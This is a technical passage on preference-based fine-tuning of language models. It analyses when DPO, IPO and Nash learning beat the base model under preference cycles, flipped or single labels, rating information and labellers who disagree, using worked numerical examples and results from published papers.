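If the pairs come from the base model (μ = π_ref) and the policy can take any form, its win rate against the base model is at least one half, even when no single score can explain the labels. (A later section deals with policies of restricted form.) This result does not appear to have been published, but it follows from the covariance formula in the previous section, which holds for any preference probabilities when the fitted score r̂ replaces the true one. By that formula, the win rate is at least one half whenever g(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β) and the Borda score B(y) against the base model have a covariance of zero or more over the base model's responses. When μ = π_ref, r̂ ranks responses in the same order as B, so g is an increasing function of B and the covariance cannot be negative.

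The population optimum therefore wins at least half the time for every β, whatever the preferences are, provided the loss has a finite minimum, which it does if no preference is certain. The win rate equals one half only if, on every prompt, all of the base model's responses have the same Borda score.

The 0.9 cycle shows how this works. Let the base model give A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its usual response is C, and B is good at beating C, so B has the highest Borda score:

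- A: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22
- B: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78
- C: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.50

Solving the first-order condition gives fitted scores of −1.357 for A, 1.357 for B and 0 for C. At β = 1, DPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.021, 0.320 and 0.659, and its win rate is 58%. As β goes to 0, the probability of answering B approaches 1 and the win rate rises to 78%, the highest any policy can reach against this base model.

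The fitted scores are badly wrong about one pair, implying that A beats B only 6% of the time when the true figure is 90%. But the base model rarely produces A or B, so this error hardly affects the loss or the win rate. When μ = π_ref, the loss and the win rate give weight to the same opponents.

### Pairs drawn from elsewhere

If the pairs come from another distribution μ, g increases with the Borda score under μ, which may rank the responses differently from the Borda score against the base model. The covariance can then be negative.

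Suppose the judges and base model stay the same, but the pairs come from a model μ that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The usual opponent is now B, which A beats. The Borda scores under μ are 0.78 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.22 for C. DPO therefore shifts probability towards A, the response that does worst against the base model.

| β | Pairs from the base model | Pairs from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
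|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.9% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| 1 | 58.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 | 68.2% | 26.3% |
| → 0 | 78.0% | 22.0% |

Both columns give win rates against the base model. In the second column, a smaller β lowers the win rate because it lets the policy move further in the wrong direction. The results also depend on the source of the pairs. When the three responses are equally common, all Borda scores are 0.5 and DPO leaves the base model unchanged. When most of the responses in the pairs are A, DPO favours C.

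The usual checks on training would not reveal the problem. Excluding pairs of identical responses, the fitted scores in the second column agree with 85% of the labels, and no predictor could agree with more than 90%. A developer who checked only accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source would conclude that training had gone well, even though the model at β = 1 loses to its base model 62% of the time.

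The misfit can disappear from the data if labellers never see one of the pairs. Suppose they compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A. The scores log 9, 0 and −log 9 then fit every recorded preference perfectly, so the excess loss is zero. But DPO's optimum against the same base model has a win rate of 29% at β = 1 and 22% as β goes to 0. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar point using a cycle that comes from three groups of annotators, where omitting one pair from the data can change which response RLHF favours.

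Small changes in the mix of pairs can also change which response DPO favours. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three responses and two equally large groups of labellers, in which the first two responses appear equally often in the pairs. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses which of the first two responses DPO favours. They stress that this happens even with unlimited data and every response covered. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves more generally that whenever a fitted Bradley-Terry model fails to match the true preferences, another distribution over the same responses would produce different score differences.

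DPO can lose to the base model even without a cycle. In the example with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, B has a higher Borda score than A if most of the pairs involve C. Suppose the pairs are drawn from (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the base model is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so it mostly answers A. As β goes to 0, DPO's optimum approaches always answering B, and its win rate approaches 44%. But the effect is much weaker than in the cycle. The win rate is still 50.7% at β = 1, and it falls below 50% only when β is below about 0.07.

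The source of the pairs cannot cause a loss if the responses can be ranked so that each one beats any given opponent at least as often as every lower-ranked response does. Psychologists call this condition strong stochastic transitivity. A higher-ranked response then has at least as high a Borda score under every μ, so the covariance cannot be negative. The condition is weaker than assuming a score, and any score with an increasing link satisfies it. The example above does not satisfy it, because B does better than A against C.

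All this assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. If a dataset always pairs certain kinds of response with each other, some responses are compared with weaker alternatives than others are, and the fitted scores need not follow the Borda scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, which evaluates methods by average benefit to users instead of win rate, finds that the worst case for RLHF and DPO becomes much worse when the responses in a pair are correlated.

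### Repeated rounds of training

If the guarantee requires pairs from the base model, developers can sample fresh pairs from it before training. Some repeat the process, using each trained model as the base model and the source of pairs for the next round. By the argument above, each new model wins at least half the time against its predecessor. But if no single score explains the labels, a model from a later round may still win less than half the time against the original.

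In the cycle example, with β = 0.5 in every round, the calculation gives the following:

| Round | A | B | C | Win rate against previous model | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 | | |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.652 | 0.345 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.989 | 0.007 | 63% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.788 | 0.000 | 58% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.956 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 80% | 24% |

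The policy first moves from C to B. Once B is common, A becomes the best reply. The fourth model has the highest win rate against its predecessor and the lowest against the original. This cannot happen when a single score exists, because each round then multiplies the probabilities by an increasing function of that score, and any number of rounds combined does the same.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this kind of process for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that, as Shirali and colleagues note, uses the Borda score as its objective. The paper shows that when preferences form a cycle, repeated training can oscillate and never settle. Larger steps, a larger cycle margin and a greater share of pairs from the current model all make oscillation more likely. Anchoring the policy to a fixed reference model and mixing in pairs from other sources both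 help to prevent it, but pairs from other sources can also make a single round of DPO lose.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes training a preference model instead of fitting a score. The model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle. With unlimited data, its estimates also don't depend on how often each pair occurs, as long as every pair does occur.

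The next step is to look for a policy that no other policy beats. This turns training into a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that their response wins. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the payoff to π against π' is

V(π, π') = W(π, π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The two players' payoffs always sum to one. The paper proves that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Both players use the same policy, π*, at this equilibrium.

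The guarantee against the base model follows in two lines. The opponent cannot gain by switching from π* to any π', so V(π*, π') ≥ V(π*, π*) = 1/2. Setting π' = π_ref gives

W(π*, π_ref) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

The equilibrium policy thus beats the base model by a margin that grows with its distance from that model. The proof requires no score and no assumption about where the pairs come from. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that without the penalty, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. In voting theory, such a policy is called a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues point out that if one response beats all others by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that response. A random mixture is needed only when no such response exists.

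The equilibrium has a form that makes it easy to compare with DPO:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(B(y)/τ), where B is the Borda score against π* itself.

DPO ranks responses by how well they do against the responses in the data, while Nash learning rates them against the policy's own responses. In the cycle, the equilibrium without a penalty gives A, B and C with equal probability and wins exactly 50% of the time against the base model. With τ = 0.1, the win rate is just over 57%. A policy that always answers B would reach 78%, but would lose nine times in ten to one that always answers A. Nash learning accepts a lower win rate against the base model to protect against every other opponent. Someone who cares only about beating the base model, and can draw pairs from it, would do better with DPO at a small β.

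*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also argues that its solution is more stable. In one example, the combined preferences of three nearly equal groups of people form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group abruptly changes which response has the highest fitted score, but only slightly changes the equilibrium mixture. This contrast applies to RLHF without a KL penalty. With a fixed β, DPO's policy would also change smoothly.

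The main algorithm for Nash learning, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a mixture of itself and the base model, so it has to generate and compare new responses throughout training, whereas DPO needs only a fixed set of records. The paper proves that Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps, but only for a policy that stores a separate probability for every response. The version for language models mixes the two models one token at a time, which differs slightly from the mixture in the proof. The guarantee is also for the learned preference model, so it applies to real judges only as far as that model predicts their preferences correctly.

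Comparing responses in pairs also takes a lot of computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank candidates with a pairwise model grows with the square of their number. It describes an existing alternative that represents each response by a short list of numbers instead of a single score. This method can still represent cycles, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

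The original experiments do not show that Nash learning is needed to beat a base model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trained models to summarise forum posts and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The RLHF model beat the base model 99% of the time, and the Nash-MD models beat it 96% to 99% of the time. The Nash-MD models won 28% to 60% of comparisons against the RLHF model, depending on the mixture they trained against. A model trained specifically to beat the base model had the lowest win rate against it, 94%. The paper warns against using these results to judge which method is better, because RLHF and Nash learning relied on different learned models of preference.

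More recent results suggest that the methods often agree. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the same ideas without retraining, by sampling several responses from a model and choosing among them. In 73.8% of samples of 64 responses, the response with the highest Borda score also beat every other response by majority, so choosing by Borda score or by Nash equilibrium gave the same answer. Fine-tuning with Nash-MD raised the average result against the responses that people had preferred in the dataset, but most of this gain came from turning losses into draws. Draws rose from 42.3% to 59.0% of comparisons, while the share of wins did not increase.

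## Labels without randomness and labels flipped by error

The population results so far assume that DPO has enough labels to learn how often each response wins, and that no response wins every time. In real datasets, some judges give the same answer whenever they compare the same pair, most pairs have only one label, and some labels are mistakes. These problems arise even when a true score exists.

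### Labels that are always the same

If judges always prefer y to y', the log-odds are infinite, and no finite score difference can reproduce them. The DPO loss on this pair is −log σ(m), where m is again the quantity inside σ, so the loss keeps falling as m grows. Azar and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy gives y' a probability of zero, whatever β is.

The KL penalty has gradually less effect as preferences approach certainty. With two equally likely responses and β = 4, the optimum gives the better one a probability of 0.63 if judges prefer it 90% of the time, 0.76 at 99%, 0.85 at 99.9%, and 1 at 100%.

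This doesn't necessarily lower the win rate. In the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good response, judges who never err would lead DPO to the 90% ceiling at every β. But β then no longer limits how far the model moves, which matters when the labels poorly reflect what judges prefer.

### One label per pair

With few labels per pair, even uncertain preferences can look certain. If judges prefer y with probability 0.8, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time. A single label always gives an observed frequency of 0 or 1.

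For example, judges might prefer the better of two responses 55% of the time, while the base model gives each response half the time. A developer collects one label and trains with DPO until the model fits it fully. If the label favours the better response, which has probability 0.55, the model always gives that response, and its win rate against the base model is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 52.5%. If the label favours the worse response, which has probability 0.45, the win rate is 47.5%.

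The average win rate over both cases is 50.25%. With unlimited labels, DPO at β = 1 would reach the same win rate by raising the better response's probability from 0.50 to only 0.55. This requires a KL divergence of 0.005, compared with 0.693 for fitting the single label.

The average can also fall below one half. If judges prefer the better response with probability p and the base model gives it with probability q, the average win rate after fitting one label is

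1/2 + (p − 1/2)(p − q).

When q is 0.8 and p is 0.55, the win rate against the base model is 48.75%, because training has replaced an 80% chance of the better response with a 55% chance. The guarantee for the population optimum therefore does not hold for training on single labels, even if they follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Real training is usually less extreme. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so labels on similar pairs partly average out, and developers can stop training early. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is also less prone to these extremes, because developers regularise the fitted score function, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate score function to regularise.

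They demonstrated the problem with three responses, a, b and c, and one label per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. At every regularisation strength they tried, DPO converged to always giving a. They also claim that a response with no recorded wins ends up with zero probability. The records they print for this case never include that response, so the loss would not push its probability towards zero. The claim holds for a response that appears in the records and always loses, which will be common when the dataset is small.

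### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues' alternative is IPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO in effect maximises average log-odds, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the average preference probability, which cannot exceed 1:

W(π, μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where μ supplies the compared responses and τ is the regularisation strength. Like the earlier policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence, the optimum multiplies π_ref(y) by an exponential of the Borda score, here exp(B_μ(y)/τ), and rescales.

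Let h(y, y') be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the base model, so that m = βh. At IPO's optimum, h(y, y') = (B_μ(y) − B_μ(y'))/τ. The Borda scores B_μ lie between 0 and 1, so h cannot exceed 1/τ.

Nobody observes the Borda scores directly, but Azar and colleagues prove that the labels can stand in for them. Let I be 1 if y wins and 0 if y' wins. Minimising the average of (h(y, y') − I/τ)² gives the same policy as using the true Borda scores. Each record supplies two such terms, one for each order of the responses, and adding them gives the IPO loss, up to a constant:

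E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²].

With a single label, IPO's target gap is therefore 1/(2τ), while DPO's is infinite. If two responses are equally common and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. In the 55% example, a label favouring the worse response lowers the win rate to 49.4% at τ = 1, compared with 47.5% for fully fitted DPO.

IPO does not assume a Bradley-Terry score, but the proof requires both responses in a pair to come independently from μ. It also requires μ and the base model to cover the same responses, since otherwise many policies minimise the loss. Because IPO uses Borda scores under μ, it can lose to the base model when the pairs do not come from that model. In the 0.9 cycle with pairs from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), IPO would favour A, as DPO did.

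With unlimited data and independent pairs, DPO and IPO rank responses in the same order. This casts doubt on one of Azar and colleagues' examples, in which DPO favours the first of four responses and IPO favours the fourth. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. If all four are equally common, it has the highest Borda score, so DPO would also favour it given unlimited data. The reported difference probably comes from sampling or fitting.

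Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on such small examples. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared IPO with DPO on maths problems, where labels have no randomness because an answer is either correct or not. They sampled eight answers per problem, paired a correct one with an incorrect one, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these pairs. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 35.0% for the base model, 41.0% for DPO and 43.1% for IPO.

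We can convert these figures to win rates by counting a correct answer as a win over an incorrect one, and any other pair as a tie. The win rate is then one half plus half the difference in accuracy, which gives 53% for DPO and 54% for IPO. However, on the competition problems of AIME 2024, DPO's accuracy fell from 23.3% to 6.7%, which gives a win rate of about 42%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so DPO solved five fewer.

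### Flips at a uniform rate

Now suppose that a fraction ε of labels are recorded the wrong way round, regardless of the responses. Labellers might press the wrong button, for example. The observed preference probability is

ε + (1 − 2ε) p(y ≻ y' | x).

Averaging over opponents gives the same formula for Borda scores, so each score becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) times its old value. If ε is below one half, the order of the scores does not change. DPO's population optimum, when trained on pairs from the base model, therefore still wins at least half the time against the base model according to the true preferences.

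The flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because no response can now win more than a share 1 − ε of its comparisons. The fitted scores also move closer together, so the gain shrinks at a given β. For the poor, fair and good responses, the population optimum has the following win rates against the base model:

| Flip rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.2% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
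| 20% | 56.9% | 63.5% | 76.0% |
| 40% | 52.1% | 54.3% | 76.0% |

With unlimited data, uniform flips act much like a larger β. Halving β roughly cancels the effect of flipping 20% of the labels.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern in simulations where the true score was a weighted sum of features. The angle between the fitted and true weights shows whether the model ranks responses by the right criteria, while the length of the fitted weights determines how strong the predicted preferences are. When they flipped 10% to 40% of labels at random, correcting for the flip rate reduced the total relative error from 0.632 to 0.406. The angle error was 0.383 with or without the correction, so the correction improved only the length.

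### Flips that depend on the response

The order of the responses can change if labelling errors are more common for some responses than for others. Suppose judges prefer the better of two responses with probability 0.7, but 30% of the labels in its favour are flipped and no labels against it are. The better response then has an observed win rate of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A model that always follows the observed majority will give the worse response every time. Against a base model that gives each response half the time, it wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 40% of the time. Only 21% of all labels are wrong here, and a uniform flip rate of 21% would not have changed the order.

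A large β limits the fall in win rate, because the observed preference is so close to even. The win rate is 49.8% at β = 1 and 48.0% at β = 0.1. Flipped labels most easily reverse the order of two responses when the true preference between them is close to even. If the better response is truly preferred with probability p, the order reverses once more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the labels favouring it are flipped. This threshold is 44% for p = 0.9 but only 9% for p = 0.55.

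Luo and colleagues point out that such errors can look like a different preference. Suppose labellers want accurate answers but mark the longer answer as the winner whenever length and accuracy conflict. Their labels then look the same as correct labels from people who prefer longer answers, and DPO learns to prefer longer answers. Luo and colleagues' own method stays close to that DPO model if it starts from it.

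In simulations where label flips were tied to an irrelevant feature, the best robust method reduced the average angle error only slightly, from 0.591 with DPO to 0.566. Training on corrected labels reduced it to 0.153.

### Versions of DPO that allow for flips

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes a uniform flip rate that the developer supplies. Write L(y, y') for the DPO loss when y is recorded as the winner. The cDPO loss is

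(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) + ε L(y_l, y_w).

On a single label, the cDPO loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, so cDPO also prevents m from growing without limit. But it adds noise to labels that are already noisy. If the true preference probability is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed probability is 0.74, and cDPO with ε = 0.2 predicts 0.644.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead. Their robust DPO (rDPO) loss is

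[(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The average of this loss over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, so rDPO recovers 0.9 in the example with unlimited data. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known, although in practice they choose it by cross-validation. They prove an error bound that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), for a simplified class of policies and a base model that covers the relevant features well. To keep the same bound, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

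They also consider the loss −log((1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)), which comes from the exact likelihood of the flipped labels, and object that it is a biased estimate of the clean loss. Its value is biased, but with unlimited data its minimum is still at the true preference probability.

However, rDPO makes the problem of single labels worse. In its gradient, each record's weight is the DPO weight plus a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), so the push towards the recorded winner never falls to zero. When a pair has only one label, the loss has no lower bound.

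Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier and flipped each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 for DPO on the flipped labels, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. IPO's finite target did not protect it against frequent flips. The test suits rDPO because the flips were uniform and all near-ties had been removed.

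Other methods do not need a known flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that the Bradley-Terry model generates a true label, which is then flipped with a probability that depends on features of the record. Its method learns these probabilities along with the policy. Luo and colleagues note that the method converges to the right answer only if the assumed form of the flip probability is correct.

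*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own judgement, comparing each pair's m with a running average over recent batches. The method mostly keeps the label when m is unusually high, mostly reverses it when m is unusually low, and gives more weight to treating the pair as a tie when m is near the average. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the model's judgement is uninformative at first.

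Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means trust the label, 1/2 means ignore it and 0 means reverse it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the label clearly conflicts with the model's ranking of the two responses. The method works only if most labels are correct and the initial DPO model's rankings are already roughly correct.

Having only one label per pair limits how well any such method can detect flipped labels. Suppose we know the true preference probabilities, and each label is equally likely to have been flipped or not. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the true score difference. For a pair that judges split 70:30, the guess is wrong 30% of the time, because a flipped label looks the same as a genuine minority vote.

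Luo and colleagues compared several methods on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated preferences, and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. A separately trained scoring model compared each method's responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, not with those of the base model. A win rate of 50% therefore means that a method did as well as DPO without flipped labels.

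| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, true flip rate given | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true flip rate given | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

As the theory predicts, cDPO weakens the signal further and rDPO recovers part of it. (In contrast, *CompassDPO* (2026) found on a safety dataset that both methods slowed DPO's decline, though their performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.)

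The performance of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO hardly dropped. This is more likely because they stop training from pushing the model towards labels that are hard to fit, right or wrong, than because they found the wrong labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, and RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped.

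DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped probably still beat its base model. Against DPO trained on clean labels, the base model won 21.6% of comparisons in Cho and colleagues' version of the benchmark, while DPO with 30% of labels flipped won 34.5% in Luo and colleagues' test. The comparison is indirect, because Cho and colleagues trained DPO for one pass through the data and Luo and colleagues for two.

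### Ratings as a measure of preference strength

A single label shows which response won but not by how much. Some datasets also include a rating for each response, and the gap between the ratings can indicate how strong the preference is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to use this gap. Here, Δ is the winner's rating minus the loser's, and h is short for h(y_w, y_l).

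| Method | Loss on one record | Target of βh for one label |
|---|---|---|
| RDPO | −log σ(βh − (β/β₁)Δ) | infinite |
| RIPO | (βh − (β/β₁)Δ − 1/2)² | 1/2 + (β/β₁)Δ |
| ML-RDPO | −log σ(βh) + (Δ − βh)²/(2V) | finite, close to Δ when V is small |

RDPO adds the rating to the score in the RLHF objective, and a smaller β₁ gives the rating more weight. Adding the rating shifts the DPO loss but does not give it a finite minimum on a single label. RIPO makes the same change to IPO. ML-RDPO treats the rating gap as a second measurement of the score difference, with normally distributed error of variance V that is independent of the label. This adds a squared term to the loss, which keeps βh finite.

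In the 55% example, the true score difference is 0.2. If the only label favours the worse response but the ratings are accurate, ML-RDPO with β = 1 and V = 0.01 still gives the better response a probability of 0.549. Its win rate is 50.2%, compared with 47.5% for fully fitted DPO. This result requires ratings on the same scale as the log-odds, and a score out of ten may not be on that scale.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can also reduce the data needed. The standard error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the largest possible score, because the size of a score difference is hard to estimate from labels that nearly always agree. The bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially.

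They tested the methods on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback. Averaged over these models, RDPO had the highest win rate against the base model and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO and IPO. Against GPT-4, RDPO came first in three of six comparisons. UltraFeedback's labels come from the same AI ratings as the rating gaps, with the higher-rated response counting as the winner. The test therefore measures the value of knowing the size of the gap, not the value of a second opinion, and it violates ML-RDPO's independence assumption.

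To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the winner's and loser's ratings in 10% or 30% of the records. RDPO's performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. At β = 0.1, which they used for most methods, the first setting gives the rating four times as much weight as the score, and the second gives them equal weight. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result. In a separate test, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when half the records had no ratings.

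These tests corrupted the ratings but not the labels, so they do not show whether good ratings can make up for flipped labels. Viano and colleagues' theory guarantees that some value of β₁ makes RDPO's error bound no worse than DPO's, but choosing it requires knowing how accurate the ratings are, much as rDPO requires knowing the flip rate.

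## Labels pooled from people who disagree

Most preference datasets combine labels from many people. Suppose that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model but has their own scores, and that the developer pools the labels without recording who gave them. The preference probability for a pair is then an average over people,

p̄(y ≻ y' | x) = E[σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y'))],

where r_i is the score function of person i.

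The earlier results about arbitrary preference probabilities still apply to p̄. So if the pairs come from the base model, DPO's population optimum wins at least half of its comparisons against that model when the judge is a person picked at random. But a higher win rate no longer means that people are better off on average.

### Averaging probabilities

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Pooling labels averages the labellers' probabilities, which can break this rule. Suppose half the labellers give A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half answer at random. The pooled labels favour A over B with probability 0.690, B over C with probability 0.690, and A over C with probability 0.741. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two probabilities would imply 0.833 for the third.

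This misfit does little harm, because a single score still explains the labels if we replace the logistic link with a flatter one, F(t) = σ(t)/2 + 1/4. More generally, if all labellers rank the responses in the same order, the pooled preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and DPO learns that order from independent pairs drawn from any distribution that covers all the responses. Training then shifts probability towards responses that everyone likes at least as much as the ones they replace, so no labeller is worse off on average.

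Disagreement about the order is more serious. In one example, three groups of equal size each give scores of 5, 2.5 and 0 to their first, second and third choices. The first group ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The pooled labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.618. No single score function fits these pooled labels under any increasing link, although each person's own labels fit one perfectly.

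### More wins and lower utility

To say whether people are better off on average, we have to compare how strongly different people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* does this by giving each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A person's Bradley-Terry score for a response is κ times their utility, where κ controls how reliably people choose the response with higher utility. (The paper calls this constant β, but here β is DPO's regularisation strength.) When one response has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, a person picks the first 73% of the time at κ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at κ = 5.

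Now suppose that κ = 5 and there are two responses. For 60% of people, A has utility 0.4 and B has utility 0. For the other 40%, A has utility 0 and B has utility 1. The pooled probability that A beats B is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−5) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531.

So A wins about 53% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for B. If the base model gives each response half the time, its average utility is 0.32. Replacing it with a model that always answers A raises the win rate to 51.6% and lowers average utility by 0.08. Each person in the majority gains 0.2, and each in the minority loses 0.5.

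DPO moves in this direction at every β. Its optimum multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by the pooled odds raised to the power 1/β, so a small β turns a narrow majority in the labels into a large one in the model's answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) concludes that RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority in such two-outcome disagreements, and gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. In the example, β = 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.78 and lowers average utility to 0.276. At β = 0.01 the model almost always answers A.

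The reversal happens because a preference probability can't go above 1. The minority's preference is 2.5 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves each person's choice probability only 1.3 times as far from one half. When people choose less sharply (lower κ), the logistic function is closer to a straight line, so strong preferences count for more. In this example, B wins the pooled comparison once κ falls below about 3.8.

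We can also calculate how high a win rate must be to rule out a fall in average utility. Both the win rate and the change in utility are averages over the same draws of a person, a prompt and two responses. In the worst case at κ = 5, 74% of people prefer the new model's response by 0.355 and 26% prefer the old one's by 1. Average utility then stays the same while the new model wins 63.3% of the time. Any higher win rate guarantees an increase in average utility, but a lower one does not. This threshold is only 50.5% at κ = 1 but about 74% at κ = 10.

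### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* studies how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. It considers one prompt with finitely many responses and lets the number of labellers grow without limit. Each labeller compares the same number of pairs, and both responses in a pair are drawn independently from a distribution μ that covers all responses.

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility of any policy to the average utility of the method's policy. When the KL divergence from the base model is limited, the best policy must also stay within the limit, and the worst case is taken over all base models and limits as well as populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy. In the example above, a policy that always answers A has a ratio of 0.40/0.24, or 1.67.

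The main bounds depend on one quantity,

D = (κ/4) / (σ(κ) − 1/2) = (κ/2) · (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ)).

The numerator of D is the slope of the choice probability with respect to utility near a tie. The denominator is the average slope between a tie and the largest possible difference in utility. D is therefore how many times more each unit of utility changes the choice probability in a weak preference than in the strongest one. It is 2.53 at κ = 5 and approaches κ/2 as κ grows.

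If each person gives a single label, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. The proof uses a population whose labels are uninformative. A minority gives utility 1 to one special response and 0 to the rest. The majority gives a small utility ε to every response except the special one, which gets 0. We can choose the size of the minority so that the special response wins exactly half its comparisons.

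At κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, this requires a minority of about 20%. The special response then has an average utility of 0.199 and every other response has 0.080, a ratio of 2.48, which approaches D as ε shrinks. Yet every preference probability is one half, so the labels would have the same distribution whichever response was the special one. With many responses, a method has almost no chance of picking the right one. Measuring win rates would not help either, because every policy has a win rate of exactly 50% against the base model.

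The argument must change when each person labels several pairs, because a method could then detect that the same people always choose the special response. The paper extends the bound to methods that, when a response loses to every other by majority, choose it with probability at most one divided by the number of responses. It does this by raising the majority's utility slightly, so that the special response narrowly loses every comparison. RLHF without a KL limit and Nash learning are both such methods. The paper leaves open whether a little extra information about people's preferences would allow a better guarantee.

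### Bounds for RLHF, DPO and Nash learning

RLHF and DPO share the same bounds because they fit the same scores to the pooled labels. Without a KL limit, both choose the response with the highest Borda score under μ. The paper proves that their distortion is at most D² and always greater than D. For large κ, it is at least about κ, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. Putting numbers into its formulas gives the following:

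| Sharpness κ | Minimum for any method (one label each) | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

A KL limit makes the worst case for RLHF and DPO much worse, as the distortion then grows exponentially in κ. The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. A 6.3% minority gives b utility 1 and both a and c utility 0. Everyone else gives c utility 1, a utility 0.2 and b utility 0. At κ = 5, b beats c 6.9% of the time and a beats c 4.8% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers b. If nearly all pairs involve c, b therefore gets a higher fitted score than a.

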